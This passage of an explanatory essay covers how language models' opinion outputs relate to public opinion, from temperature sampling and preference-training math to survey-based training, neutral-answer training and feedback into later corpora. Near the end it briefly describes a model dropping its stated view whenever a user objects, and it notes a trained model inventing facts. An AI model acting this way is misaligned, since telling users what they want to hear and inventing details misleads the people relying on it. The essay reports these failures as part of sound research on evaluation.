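| Extremely high | Nearly 50% | Just over 50% |

No temperature gives the residents' 60/40 split. Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that changing the temperature can't change how a model ranks the answers, so a model that ranks them wrongly will do so at every temperature.

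Many programs also discard unlikely continuations. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely continuations, up to a set share of the total probability, such as 90 per cent. If five residents in a thousand want to ban bicycles and the model gives their view a matching probability of 0.5 per cent, top-p sampling would normally remove it.

The formula treats each view as a single output, such as "yes" or "no". In a longer answer, the program applies the temperature to each piece of text in turn, which can favour a minority view. Suppose 20 per cent of posts support the ban and all begin with "Yes", while the 80 per cent that oppose it begin with ten different words, at 8 per cent each. A program that always picks the most likely word will start with "Yes" and argue for the ban.

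High temperatures also damage the text. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1, it kept using the same name for the doctor. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

### The preference-training formula

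Preference training can change the order of the answers. In its standard form, raters compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who prefer y to y′ is

p = e^r(y) ÷ (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)).

The company then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from the earlier model, π_ref. It maximises

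Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the new probability of answer y and β sets the strength of the pull towards the earlier model. To find the best π, set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps, which give

ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant.

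So training multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r(y)/β). When there are two answers, Slocum and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model to get

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β).

Suppose the town's raters split 60/40 in favour of the ban, as the residents do, and β is 0.1. The starting odds on the supporters' answer are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by (60/40)¹⁰, which is about 58, so the new odds are about 14 to 1. The supporters' answer now dominates, appearing about 94 per cent of the time, which is further from the residents' 60 per cent than an even split would be.

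| β | Share of answers for the ban |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.23 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. A value of about 0.23 would happen to match the residents. On a question where the starting model is evenly divided and 70 per cent of raters favour one side, the same value would give that side about 98 per cent of the answers.

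The corpus still affects the result when raters are closely divided. With β at 0.1, about 53.5 per cent of raters must support the ban to offset the model's initial lean against it. If the raters split evenly, training leaves the model's 20/80 split unchanged.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula describes the best possible solution, which real training may not reach. Results of this kind assume that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the best one (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). Companies may stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started.

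The reward model must also learn the raters' split exactly. With more than two answers, one set of scores has to fit every comparison, which is impossible if majority preferences form a cycle. The share of raters who prefer one answer to another, p, may also differ from the share who hold the opinion it expresses. A supporter of the ban might prefer a well-written answer opposing it to a rude one supporting it.

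The loss of variety in a model's answers seems to come more from the goal of maximising the average reward, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, than from the pull towards the earlier model, as Slocum and colleagues argue. Removing that pull would reduce variety further. Xiao and colleagues show that without it, a 51/49 split among raters produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that variety keeps falling during training when nothing holds the model near its starting point. Slocum and colleagues are right, though, that a single setting can't control both how varied the answers are and how closely the model stays to its starting point.

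### When concentration helps

By the same arithmetic, later training can make a model more impartial. Suppose the starting model opposes the ban 78.7 per cent of the time, supports it 20 per cent of the time and writes a balanced answer 1.3 per cent of the time. Half the raters like the balanced answer best, 30 per cent prefer the answer supporting the ban and 20 per cent prefer the answer opposing it. If a single set of scores fits their preferences and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the balanced answer about 91 per cent of the time.

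This may partly explain why post-trained assistants so often present both sides. But if raters preferred answers that took their own side, the same training would produce a partisan model.

### Matching the raters' split

Slocum and colleagues propose replacing the single pull with two terms. One, with weight α, rewards variety, and the other, with weight β, penalises text that the earlier model finds unlikely. The best solution becomes

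π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p^(1/α).

With β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the supporters' share in the town from 94 to 79 per cent. At α = 1 it is 57 per cent, close to the raters' 60 per cent. The starting model still has some influence, so the match is exact only if that model was evenly divided.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than ordinary temperature on all nine combinations of measures in the main comparison. The quality of the answers fell as α rose, though they never became mostly nonsense, and the method worked best with α well below 1.

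One reason may be that raters disagree by mistake as well as on principle. In the study's data, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of this was probably noise. A model that reproduces every disagreement will also reproduce the errors.

For a political test, the researchers had each model write 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". Another model scored how much each response agreed with its statement. At α = 0.2, the stances varied more than after standard training, and the text stayed more coherent than at a high temperature. But the researchers didn't compare the stances with a survey, so the test doesn't show whether the added variety matches anyone's opinions.

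Xiao and colleagues remove the pull towards the earlier model and reward variety with a weight of 1. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, this is the only rule of its kind that always matches the reward model's split. In the town example, it would give a 60/40 split from any starting point.

In practice, the plain version wrote unnatural text. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard training. Because meaningless strings of text vastly outnumber meaningful ones, a rule that rewards variety can spread probability over the meaningless ones. The researchers therefore applied the rule only to answers that the earlier model considered reasonably likely, and kept the usual pull for the rest.

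This version produced readable text and reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. At β = 0.1, which is within the usual range, the best improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. Answers also became much longer. Like Slocum and colleagues, the team measured success without a survey, so if the reward model misrepresents the public, its errors would carry over to the language model.

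### Matching survey answers

A more direct approach is to train on survey results. Jo trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give each option on American opinion questions a probability matching the share of people who chose it. This is still likelihood training, but the target shares come from the survey instead of the corpus.

| Method | Average distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
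| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained on surveys, new questions | 0.13 |

The third method is unrealistic because choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing how people answered it. The trained model did nearly as well on questions it hadn't seen. Training on one topic usually helped with others, especially related ones. For instance, training on political questions improved the match on trust in institutions.

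Open answers were harder to match. Jo also used questions from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess the most common answers given by 100 people. On new questions, training reduced the total variation distance only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For about a fifth of these questions, the model still produced no answer that matched a human answer.

The training also had side effects. The model trained on opinion surveys became worse at general-knowledge questions. The one trained on *Family Feud* became better at them, but it cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines. The model was very small, so larger ones might be less affected, but Jo's results are a good reason for developers to check abilities that seem unrelated to opinions.

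Correcting how a model represents one group can also leave another badly represented. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. They then trained each model on the five groups it represented worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, the error fell by 16.8 per cent and its answers for all five groups improved. But after training, elderly Chinese people replaced elderly Americans as its worst-represented groups.

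*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids training on opinions. The method uses public statistics to divide a country's population into groups by traits such as age, gender and religion. A model writes several perspectives for each group and estimates how someone with each perspective would answer. The method then averages the estimates within each group and across groups.

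The researchers tested this method on 2,088 questions covering 131 countries. Its error was 8.4 to 26.4 per cent lower than that of an earlier method that combines models trained on different communities' text. In a separate comparison using four models, it did better than a method trained on survey answers for three of them, but much worse for the fourth.

Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. This is surprising because weighting by size would give the right national answer if the estimates for the groups and their sizes were accurate. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, which helps explain the result. So the method's best estimates come from weighting groups equally, which fits poorly with the principle of giving each person an equal say.

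All these repairs need information that the corpus doesn't reliably contain. Jo and Czolgowski and Iyasele use surveys, while Wu and colleagues use population statistics and need surveys to check the results. Methods that match raters' preferences would mirror the town only if the raters were a fair sample of its residents and chose answers based on their own opinions.

A developer who has survey results could have the model report them instead of training it to express each opinion in proportion. Methods for matching those proportions are more useful for questions nobody has surveyed, but their errors are also hardest to detect there.

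### Training for balanced answers

Restoring impartiality doesn't require knowing how many people hold each view, but someone has to decide what a good balanced answer looks like. Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy for this purpose in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*. They built a dataset of 300 questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States, such as lowering the drinking age.

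A longer account, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes how four writers of different religions, races and countries criticised one another's drafts. If the writers couldn't agree after two rounds of revision, they dropped the example. They also wrote one-sided answers so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. At least three people scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted an average of 3 or more as neutral.

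The team first trained a model of about 20 billion parameters to imitate the 132 best answers. They then trained a reward model on all 300 and used it for preference training, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They tested the model with ten versions of a question on each of 119 topics, 30 of which were not in the training data. The table gives the results for those 30 topics, as judged by another model.

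| Model | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 55% | 27% |
| Original, with written instructions | 80% | 31% | 57% |
| Imitates good answers, with instructions | 98% | 66% | 31% |
| Full training, with instructions | 99% | 86% | 9% |
| Full training, without instructions | 94% | 73% | 12% |

Written instructions nearly doubled the share of neutral answers but made the answers cruder. Training on a few hundred careful examples made them more neutral and more informative, and it worked as well on new topics as on familiar ones. This is good evidence that such training can teach a model the form of a balanced answer.

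It is weaker evidence that the answers are fair. The judging model agreed with people's labels on 95 per cent of the original 300 examples, but the researchers didn't ask people on opposing sides to rate the trained model's answers. They also saw the model invent facts, so some of the added details may be false.

Three of the ten test questions asked only for arguments on one side, but the test still rewarded a neutral answer. A resident who wants help with a leaflet against the ban might therefore also get arguments for it. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, let users ask for arguments on only one side.

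The dataset also departs from Wikipedia's policy by allowing scientific studies and widespread moral positions to appear on an equal footing. Hoffmann and colleagues allow this because they want people to understand one another. They exclude topics with a scientific consensus, which reduces the risk of false balance, but less so on questions that mix values with settled facts, such as the car ban.

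This repair also makes mirroring impossible by design. A model that gives a balanced answer 99 per cent of the time almost never expresses either camp's opinion, so a developer can't apply both kinds of repair to the same answers.

### Feedback into later corpora

People publish text that assistants write, and companies may train later models on it. Suppose assistants write a tenth of the next corpus about the car ban and favour the ban 94 per cent of the time, while the rest still divides 20/80 for and against. Support in the new corpus rises from 20 to about 27 per cent, although no resident has changed their mind. If the assistants wrote only balanced answers, the one-sided texts would still divide 20/80, but the next model would be trained on many more balanced texts.

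*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combined several AI detectors, corrected for their errors, and found that the amount of AI-generated text on the web is growing at an accelerating rate. About four-fifths of the increase came from sites with few links to well-connected sites, while pages on the most central sites were the least likely to contain AI text. How much AI text reaches later models therefore depends partly on whether developers collect and keep pages from obscure sites.

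People may also pick up an assistant's writing habits. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) cites evidence that the language of human-written online content changed after the mass adoption of language models. It also cites research on model collapse, in which models deteriorate over generations of training on AI-generated text.

These findings make feedback plausible, but they concern the amount, style and quality of text. To measure feedback on opinions, researchers would have to track the balance of views on particular questions across several generations of models and corpora, and separate the assistants' influence from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

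### Testing a repair in open-ended conversation

Most of the tests of mirroring used multiple-choice questions, where a model can match the public by getting the probabilities of a few answer letters right. Jo describes matching broader features of text, such as political leaning, as an open problem. A convincing test would use new survey questions, put to a random sample of people after the model's training had ended. Researchers would raise each question with the model in ordinary language, in 1,000 separate conversations, and have people classify the views it expressed.

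With 1,000 conversations and 1,000 survey respondents, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two percentage points between the model's answers and the survey's on an evenly divided question. Regular gaps of ten points would show that the attempt to restore mirroring had failed. The model should also match the survey much more closely than an even split between answers would, including for groups within the population, and its story writing and general knowledge should not get worse.

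Researchers should count the views again after several replies in each conversation. If the model first answers that the town should ban cars but abandons that position whenever a user objects, its final answers will reflect the opinions of whoever is asking. Researchers should also repeat the test at the temperature the company uses.

To test impartiality, supporters and opponents of a policy should hold similar conversations with the model and rate whether it treated their side fairly, while independent checkers look for factual errors. The model should also help equally well when people ask for only one side's case.

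The invented towns proposed for testing pretraining would allow a stricter test of the repair. Researchers could apply it to a model trained on documents about those towns, then hold long conversations with the model about each dispute. Readers who don't know what share of the documents supported each side could judge whether the model argues a side's case as strongly when 5 per cent of the documents support it as when 95 per cent do.
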